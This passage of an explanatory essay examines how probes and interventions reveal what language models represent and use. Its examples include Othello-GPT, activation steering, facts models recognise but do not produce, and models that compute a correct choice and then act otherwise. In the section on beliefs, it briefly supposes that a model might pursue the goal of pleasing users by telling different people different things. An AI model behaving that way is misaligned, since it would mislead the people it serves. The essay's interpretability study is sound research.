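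Nanda's team then altered the activations so that they encoded one of the opponent's discs as the player's own, or vice versa. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Suppose a row contains one of the player's discs, one of the opponent's and an empty square, in that order. The player may move to the empty square because this traps the opponent's disc. If that disc were the player's own, the row would no longer make the move legal. If the network encoded the board without using it, the alteration would not have changed its predictions.

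According to *Representation in large language models*, Nanda's team also found that, as a game goes on, the network often computes its next move before it computes the board state. This is probably because nearly every empty square is a legal move late in the game, so the network can choose a move without the board state. On the present-use view, the board state that a probe reads at that stage means nothing to the network when it makes that move, but on the dispositional view it can keep its meaning because the same encoding guides the network's moves earlier in the game.

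### Decoding from the brain

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they read a property from brain activity, which they call *decoding*. In a 2018 study that Hu and colleagues cite, Grootswagers and colleagues could use activity in broad parts of the visual system to decode the category of an object a person was looking at. But activity in only some of these parts predicted how people categorised what they saw.

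For example, scientists might be able to tell from activity in either of two brain areas whether someone is looking at an animal. The pattern in the first area might be less clear when the person is slow to answer "animal", while the clarity of the pattern in the second is unrelated to the answer. The first area is then more likely to be one the brain uses to answer. This evidence is still weaker than evidence from an intervention, since the first area might predict the answer only because both depend on a third area. The second area might also serve some other purpose, such as remembering the picture.

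### What a successful probe has found

A probe may succeed by reading a different property from the one the researchers had in mind. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The probes did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the test contained no negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added these, accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned to read a property that accompanies truth in simple statements but not in general.

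Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that a probe for grammatical categories may be recognising particular words rather than nouns or verbs as such, because most words belong to only one category. They instead predict the activations from a list of properties, leave out one property at a time, and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. In tests on older speech and text models, grammar and word meaning each improved the prediction even when the other was included.

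Shen and colleagues' method also shows why a probe's accuracy is a poor measure of importance. In one speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures don't show that the speaker's identity shapes the model's activations more. They acknowledge that their method can't show what the model uses either, because it changes nothing inside the model.

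A powerful probe might compute an answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Suppose researchers train a large probe to read the answer to "17 × 24" from a model's activations. If the activations record only the two numbers, the probe could learn to multiply them and give 408, although the model had never calculated it. Researchers therefore usually prefer small, simple probes. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe has found structure in the network or just learned the task. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues think the same question applies to newer ways of describing a network's activations, including the "J-space" of Gurnee and colleagues (2026).

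### What a failed probe has missed

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows that a failure to read information from a model can mean very little. Sion studied Gemma-4-31B-it, a language model from Google. Each prompt described branching routes with rewards at their ends, and the model had to take the first step by answering A or B. Sion tested whether a probe could use the activations just before the answer to identify, from six candidates, the second place on the route the model did not choose.

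Sion tested the probe on 293 pairs of prompts. The unchosen route differed between the two prompts in each pair, and the probe succeeded only if it was right about both. It succeeded on 2% of the pairs, compared with about 3% for guessing and 19.5% for a method that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice.

Sion then found that this kind of probe couldn't reliably identify even places that the prompt named in connection with the *chosen* action, so its failure on the unchosen route doesn't show that the activations contain nothing about that route. The probe failed partly because it represented each candidate by the numbers the model assigns to its label out of context. When Sion instead used the activations the model produces on reading the label in the prompt, a new probe identified the unchosen place for up to 82% of single prompts.

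That success was ambiguous too, because each set of routes had only two places at the second step, one on the chosen route and one on the other. A probe that could find the chosen place could therefore identify the other by elimination. Sion tried elimination, and it was correct for 81.8% of the pairs, compared with 68.8% for the probe that looked directly for the unchosen place.

For a third experiment, Sion designed pairs of prompts that ruled out this shortcut. Each prompt had two places on the unchosen side. One led to a reward in the first prompt of a pair, and the other did in the second, while the model's choice and the activations for the two labels stayed the same. Sion also checked that the probe could do easier tasks. It identified a place on the chosen route from twelve candidates with 88.6% accuracy, and how that route continued with 75.6% accuracy. For the unchosen route, its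 accuracy was 52.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

This failure is better evidence than the first one, because the probe had successfully read similar information. But it only covers one kind of probe at one point in the network. Sion doesn't conclude that the model has no representation of the route it rejects. If a later probe found one, researchers would still have to test whether it affects the choice, which none of these experiments did.

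### What an intervention can create or hide

Interventions can make a state look more important than it is. In the invented network, *b* lies between −1.5 and 1.5 for every phrase. Suppose a component affected the verb only when *b* exceeded 5. Researchers who set *b* to 10 might then change the verb, although no phrase produces that value. Someone who holds the dispositional view has to decide whether this counts as *b* controlling the verb. The same difficulty arose with the machine-code instruction that no run of the program reaches.

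In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a pattern of activations in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the pattern at ten times its original value, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. The experiment shows that the pattern can influence what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about what the pattern does at its usual strength.

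Researchers can reduce this risk by copying in activations the network produced for another real text, a method called *activation patching*. In the example, they could give "The key on the table" the value of *b* from "The teachers near the gate". The network does produce each of the resulting values for some real text, though the combination may still be new. Hu and colleagues add that the results of patching can vary with how it is done.

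Brains show a related effect. If scientists suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs other regions that depend on signals from the silenced one. So the immediate effect is a poor guide to what the region itself contributes.

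An intervention can also fail to reveal that a network uses a number. Suppose the invented network had a third number, *d*, that also tracked whether the subject was singular or plural, and used *d* only when *a* was zero. Deleting *a* would leave the output unchanged, even though the network had used *a* for every phrase until then. Something similar happens in real language models. Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that when researchers disable some components, later ones partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs.

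Researchers can check for a backup by deleting several states together. Li and colleagues did this in a 2016 experiment on mice, using the two halves of a brain area that prepares movements. The mice had to wait before moving, and activity in both halves during the wait predicted what they would do. When one half was briefly silenced, its activity soon returned to the correct pattern, but when both were silenced, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each half could evidently keep the plan and restore it in the other, so silencing only one half might have suggested that its activity didn't matter.

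A single state can also carry information about two properties. If *a* tracked both the number of the subject and the length of the phrase, changing *a* wouldn't show which of the two the network was using. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) therefore proposes checking that an intervention on one property leaves the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged.

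In the worked example, we know that *b* is idle because we are told that the network multiplies it by zero. Researchers who knew only that deleting *b* changed nothing would still have to rule out a backup.

### Three sets of criteria

Philosophers have used this research to propose criteria for when a network represents something. The table compares three proposals and shows how each applies to *b* when the network chooses between "is" and "are".

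| What the criterion asks | Harding | Herrmann and Levinstein | *Representation in large language models* | Does *b* meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state carry information about the property? | Information | Accuracy | Information | Yes |
| Is it consistent across rewordings, negations and subjects? | – | Coherence, uniformity | – | Not tested |
| Could the state be wrong? | Misrepresentation | – | – | No |
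| Could the system use the information? | – | – | Exploitability | Depends on "could" |
| Does the system use it? | Use | Use | Behaviour, role | No |

Harding, a philosopher at Stanford University, proposes a use criterion for representation, which requires that the system use the information to perform the task in question. This is close to present use, but she considers the network's states across all the inputs in a task rather than at a single moment, so the number *a* keeps its content from one phrase to the next.

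Suppose the invented network also continues phrases that end in a comma, and chooses between "who" and "which" by checking whether *b* is positive. By Harding's criteria, *b* represents whether the subject is a person when the network chooses a pronoun, but not when it chooses a verb. *Representation in large language models* objects that representations defined this way explain too little. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner finds her way between any two places in the city, not just along one route.

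Harding includes misrepresentation because she wants representations to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. For her, a state is wrong if it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property that the input lacks. The probe's mistakes on 5% of the phrases aren't enough to show that this happens. Suppose *b* is 0.4 for "The robots in the hall". The probe wrongly outputs "person", but the network still produces the right verb, because *b* doesn't affect the verb. In the pronoun task, however, the same value leads the network to produce "The robots in the hall, who", which is a mistake by the network itself. So *b* fails Harding's third criterion in the verb task because it fails the second.

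*Representation in large language models* leaves out misrepresentation. It argues that an inaccurate representation needn't cause failure. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who stays on the highways as well as a perfect map would.

Herrmann and Levinstein want to know when a network has something like a belief, so their criteria concern states that mark sentences as true or false. To apply them, we can treat *b* as the network's mark on the sentence "The subject is a person". *Accuracy* requires that the marks be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. *Coherence* requires that the marks be consistent with each other. If a model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give "Paris is in France and Proust was French" the same mark when the two halves are swapped. *Uniformity*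 requires that one method of reading the marks work across subjects, from cities to numbers. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found some evidence against uniformity in real models, where the direction that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

Their fourth criterion, use, requires only a tendency to use the state as a belief, so it is a form of dispositional use. They suggest a test in which a model reads that it is raining and that it could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state. They warn that use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because what someone does with a true belief depends on their goals.

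*Representation in large language models* requires both usability and dispositional use. Its behaviour and role conditions require the behaviour that a state helps to produce to be robust, meaning that it would continue in somewhat different circumstances, including ones that never arise. Once the network uses *b* for pronouns, *b* is a good candidate for meeting these conditions, even while the network is choosing a verb.

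Exploitability is a weaker requirement: the network only has to be *able* to make its behaviour depend on the state in a way that fits the state's content. The paper treats the success of a small probe as good evidence of this, since a large network can learn any function that such a probe can. But the original invented network, which had no pronouns to choose, multiplies *b* by zero, so it can't make anything depend on *b* until someone changes the network. The probe's success shows only that the network could *learn* to use *b*, which is the most permissive sense of being able to use it.

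All three proposals include use among their criteria, and none accepts a probe's success as enough. But none is a strict definition that would prove *b* meaningless. Harding calls her criteria building blocks for a theory. *Representation in large language models* claims that its conditions are jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. Herrmann and Levinstein treat theirs as matters of degree, and say that crediting a model with beliefs wouldn't be very useful if nothing in it met them.

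### How much learning counts?

If usability includes what a network could learn to use, it matters how much learning we allow. Mao and colleagues have tried to measure a model's *reachability*, which they define as the best performance it can be expected to attain from its current state, given a fixed amount of training and fixed rules about what the training may include. They compared two versions of the language model OLMo, saved at different stages of its development. Both initially solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, but after the same kind of further training, which rewarded correct answers, the best run of one version reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%.

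Mao and colleagues also show why information alone is a poor measure of what a model has. If a question X has exactly one correct answer Y, then H(Y|X) = 0, meaning that the question leaves no uncertainty about the answer. In this sense, "17 × 24" already carries all the information about its answer, 408, before any model has read it. Training changes how easily a model can extract that answer.

The view that a state represents whatever it carries information about has an awkward implication, which is that a model that merely recorded a question would also represent the answer. A view that counts only usable information must limit how much learning it allows to avoid this result, because with unlimited training a network that records "17 × 24" could learn to multiply.

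## A language model that has the answer and does something else

In the invented network, the number *b* affected nothing until the network had to choose pronouns. Real language models also contain information that affects one kind of output but not another, and sometimes it doesn't affect the output where it would be most useful.

### Facts a model recognises but doesn't produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models contain more facts than their answers show. They tested three fairly small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They collected 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and added the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it.

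They then scored the candidate answers in several ways. One score is the probability that the model would write the answer. Another is the probability that the model would write "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. A third comes from a probe that reads the model's activations after the model has received the question together with the candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so that it couldn't supply the facts itself. For each score they calculated

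K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
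| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first. Across all the questions, K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best score based on the model's output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

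The "True" score beat the probability of writing the answer for every model and type of question, so some facts affect a model's verdict on an answer more than they affect the answer it gives. If text counts as behaviour, these facts have meaning for the model on the dispositional view, because the model would use them if asked to check an answer.

Facts that only the probe can detect are a harder case. The probe reads a state that the model computes only after someone has supplied the answer, so it tests recognition, not recall. Gekhman and colleagues compare these facts to a word on the tip of the tongue, but a closer comparison is the woman who can't recall her old telephone number yet finds it faintly familiar in a list. She could at least say which number looked familiar, whereas some of what the probe detects in Gemma appears in neither of the other scores.

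A high K also doesn't mean that the model accepts the answer. The probe rated "Volvo Buses" the best candidate but scored it only 0.465 out of 1, slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Nor does the probe show that the model uses the information, and the model may be unable to use it without the probe. When the researchers picked whichever of the 1,000 answers the probe scored highest, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

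### The right calculation and the wrong button

A model can also write down the right answer and then not act on it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this with a game in which each of several buttons pays an uncertain reward. The player has 50 presses and must divide them between trying new buttons and pressing those that have paid well. A standard rule gives each button a value, which in the paper's examples is

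value = average reward so far + √(1 / number of presses),

and tells the player to press the button with the highest value. Untried buttons come first. Suppose green has paid 0.8 on its only press, so that its value is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. Red has paid an average of 0.6 over four presses, so its value is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. If nobody has pressed blue, the rule requires pressing blue. A greedy player presses green, the best of the buttons already tried.

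The researchers told Gemma2 27B to write out the rule, calculate the values and act on them. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. But even after a correct calculation, it made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the right choice only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy choice.) When the researchers had every button tried once at the start, the model performed almost as well as the rule. It could evidently choose well among buttons whose rewards it had seen, but it tended to ignore the part of the rule that required exploring.

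Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller versions of Gemma2, rewarding reasoning and choices that earned more in the game. Both versions came closer to the best possible play, and the smallest tried 12% more of the buttons. They conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. But these results measure how well the models play, not how often they calculate correctly and then choose something else. A model might play better because it follows its calculations more often, because it calculates better, or because it has acquired a habit of trying new buttons.

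In another experiment, they trained a model to imitate the rule's choices, and it played about as well as the rule whether or not the training examples included written calculations. We therefore can't infer from a good choice that the model used a calculation, or from a bad one that it had none.

### Newer models and models with tools

Researchers have since looked for the same gap in *agents*, language models that take actions such as placing orders or calling other software. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an imaginary electronics importer for 26 weeks. Each week the model saw signs of hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, and had to place an order and write down what it thought was happening. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each played the same fifty scenarios.

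All four models named between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Their scores on the task varied much more, from −0.23 to 0.62, on a scale where 0 is the result of a simple rule that ignores the signs and 1 is that of a near-ideal program. The two models that did worse than the simple rule named the problems slightly faster than the other two.

The weaker models may have used their diagnoses and still scored badly. Deb and Krishnan found that models sometimes ordered too little too late and sometimes paid more for protection than it was worth. A model that pays for air freight because it has diagnosed a congested port is using that diagnosis, although perhaps badly. *Representation in large language models* makes a similar point about a traveller who always lines up a map's compass the wrong way. She will reliably get lost, but she is still using the map. The near-ideal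 program also had the exact probability of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a description in words, so some of the shortfall may come from this missing information.

*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares a model's judgement about whether a task needs a tool with whether the model then calls one. On tasks that all needed a tool, one version of Qwen3-235B often judged that it needed one but didn't call it. This was 42.58 percentage points more common than the reverse, judging that no tool was needed but calling one anyway. For a version that reasons before answering, the difference was 1.96 points. The paper infers that reasoning helps the model act on its correct judgements. This is plausible, but a difference near zero shows only that the two kinds of mismatch were about equally common.

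In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured "knowing" with a probe instead of asking the model. They counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it failed at least once in ten attempts without one. They then gave four small models access to a calculator for arithmetic and a search engine for factual questions. The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need in 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of factual questions. Some of these mismatches are hardly failures, such as when Qwen3-8B used the calculator for many sums it could reliably do without one, since a careful person might do the same.

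Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to detect whether the model needed a tool and another to detect whether it was about to call one. Near the point where the model produced its next word, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, so a change along one would barely affect the reading on the other. In most of the mismatches they traced, the first probe was right about the need, but the model did the opposite. The information about need seems to resemble the idle number *b*. However, harder sums also tend to be longer, and length alone would help a probe predict failure, so the first probe may not have been reading anything like the model's awareness of its own limits.

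When the researchers let the probe decide whether Qwen3-8B called the calculator, mismatches fell from 41.58% to 9.42%. Adding a part to a system can thus let it use information it already had. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related remedy for models that write a correct algorithm but can't carry it out reliably: a separate interpreter runs the algorithm. The algorithm then controls what the combined system does, although it didn't reliably control what the model did alone. But failing to carry out an algorithm doesn't always mean ignoring it, just as someone who can explain correctly how to juggle may still drop the balls while trying to follow that explanation.

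### What an ignored calculation means to the model

In the button game, the model writes both its calculation and its choice as text. It ends its reasoning with a line naming a button, and a simple program finds that line and presses the button. If writing counts as behaviour, the calculated values guide the model's behaviour, because they affect which button its reasoning names as best. If only choices in the game count, the values guide its behaviour when it follows them, but not when it makes the greedy choice instead.

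If the narrower view is combined with present use, two calculations could be identical up to the last line and yet only one would have meaning for the model, because of a choice it made after finishing them. Dispositional use avoids this odd consequence if the model would follow its calculation in suitable circumstances. On the functional view, training matters more than the individual choice. Schmied and colleagues rewarded reasoning that led to good choices, so the reasoning arguably gained the function of guiding choices, and it would keep that function even when it failed to guide them.

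The model also takes in its own reasoning as it writes the next words, much as Otto reads his notebook. If Otto read that the museum is on 53rd Street and then walked to 42nd Street, we would suspect that he wanted to go somewhere else or had followed an old habit, not that the entry meant nothing to him.

People often fail to act on what they sincerely say. In a 2010 paper, Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and she is more surprised when a black student makes an insightful comment than when a white student does. Juliet has many of the dispositions that go with believing the races are equally intelligent but lacks many others, so Schwitzgebel concludes that it isn't quite right to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't. On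 his theory, the same conclusion seems to apply to a model that reliably calculates that blue is the best button, says so, and presses green.

Other philosophers would disagree. Tamar Gendler holds that people who tremble on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon fully believe they are safe, but also have a more automatic state, which she calls an *alief*, that makes them respond as if they weren't. Similarly, the model might believe its calculation while an automatic tendency controls its choice. A third possibility is that the model has the right beliefs but not the goals the researchers intended. A player can understand that the rule favours blue and still choose green because they would rather have its likely reward now. So a wrong choice alone doesn't show that the model lacks the belief.

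### Representing the world and having beliefs about it

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and B. A. Levinstein, treats having representations and being disposed to act as two separate requirements for having beliefs and desires. It draws on five conditions from theories of representation, and argues that language models meet all of them:

| Condition | What it requires | Some of the evidence |
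|---|---|---|
| Information | Inner states carry information about the world | Probes can read the board from a model trained on Othello |
| Causal power | Those states affect what the system does | Altering the encoded board changes the predicted moves |
| Reasoning | Their effects follow familiar patterns of reasoning | GPT-4's judgements about whether something is a mop depend more on its form and use than on why someone made it |
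| Structure | Relations between the states match relations in the world | GPT-3, given examples of "north" and "east" on a grid, can label "south" and "west" |
| Selection | A process like evolution produced the states | Training keeps changes that reduce errors |

Only the information and structure conditions could give content to a state the model never uses. The evidence for the others varies in strength. After the mop experiment, for instance, the researchers were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 has a causal model of such objects.

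Under the selection condition, a model's inner states might have the function of tracking words and not the world, because training rewards the model for predicting words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world may be a means to predicting words, since a model that represents some physics will better predict a physics textbook. They also argue that a text-only model has indirect contact with the world, because cats cause people to write about cats and that text affects the model. If this indirect contact is enough, Gemma's information could be about the Volvo bus even though Gemma has never seen one.

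Their test for dispositions to act is harder to pass. They consider two traditions. According to *interpretationism*, which they associate with Dennett and Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its complex behaviour. Whatever is inside the system, its actions must form a pattern that makes sense as the pursuit of goals. According to *representationalism*, a belief is an inner representation that plays the right causal role, which also requires a stable connection with behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive on both views, though they expect representationalists to reach an answer more easily because researchers can examine everything inside a model.

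They think the main threat is instability. A small change in a question can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing one set of goals. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one playing chess wants to win and one writing poetry has no interest in chess. Or the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. The importer experiment comes closer to testing stability than a single question does, because each model had to make 26 connected decisions. But every model received the same form of prompt, so the results don't show whether its plans would stay the same if the prompt were worded differently.

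### Is writing something a model does?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing text is a rich enough form of action for a system to have beliefs and desires. They see no reason why a human whose whole life took place in text couldn't have both. Their evidence for planning in models comes from games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. In a 2024 study, GPT-3 tended to make more generous proposals after playing the responder.

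An opposing view is that a model's outputs aren't its own actions. Some writers compare language models to libraries, which give people access to what others have written without making claims of their own. Murray Shanahan and colleagues have described chatbots as playing characters, and an actor who says "I shall kill the king" isn't planning to kill anyone. On either view, a model that writes "blue is the best button" hasn't asserted it, and the sentence isn't evidence of what the model believes.

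The comparison with libraries fits some outputs better than others, because a library can supply a book about the button game but can't calculate that blue is the best button in a game nobody has played before. The comparison with actors is harder to dismiss, because actors can reason in character, but that reasoning still guides what they say. An actor improvising a detective has to keep track of the clues to say the right lines, even if the actor believes none of them. The use requirement is about meaning, not belief, so a model may meet it by using the values to produce the text, no matter whose views the text expresses.

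In Schmied and colleagues' experiment, another program pressed the buttons for the model, but that doesn't mean none of the presses were the model's. The patient who answered questions by imagining tennis or his house also needed other people's equipment to turn his brain activity into answers, and the answers were still his because they depended on him in the right way. When the model's text contained no valid choice, the program pressed a button at random, and those presses clearly weren't the model's.

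### Reading beliefs and goals from the inside

If models can say things they don't believe, or act against what they have just calculated, researchers can't tell what models believe from their outputs alone. David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that research on the insides of AI systems should aim to identify *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. He challenges researchers to achieve *thought logging* by building a tool that records all of a system's relevant attitudes over time.

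A reliable log could distinguish between the explanations of the button game. It might record that the model believed blue had the highest value but wanted the reward it expected from green, or that the belief appeared in its written reasoning but was gone by the time it chose. Probes alone can't provide such a log, because reading "blue has the highest value" from a model's activations doesn't show whether the model believes this, wants it or is considering it.

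Someone building the log would also need to decide when a state counts as a belief. Cheng and colleagues' probe could add the entry "a calculator is needed" each time Qwen3-8B faced a hard sum. Anyone who thinks carrying information is enough could record this as something the model represents. Herrmann and Levinstein would want evidence that the model tends to use the state before they called it a belief. The log therefore couldn't by itself settle whether a state must be used to count as a belief, because its builder would already have had to answer that question.
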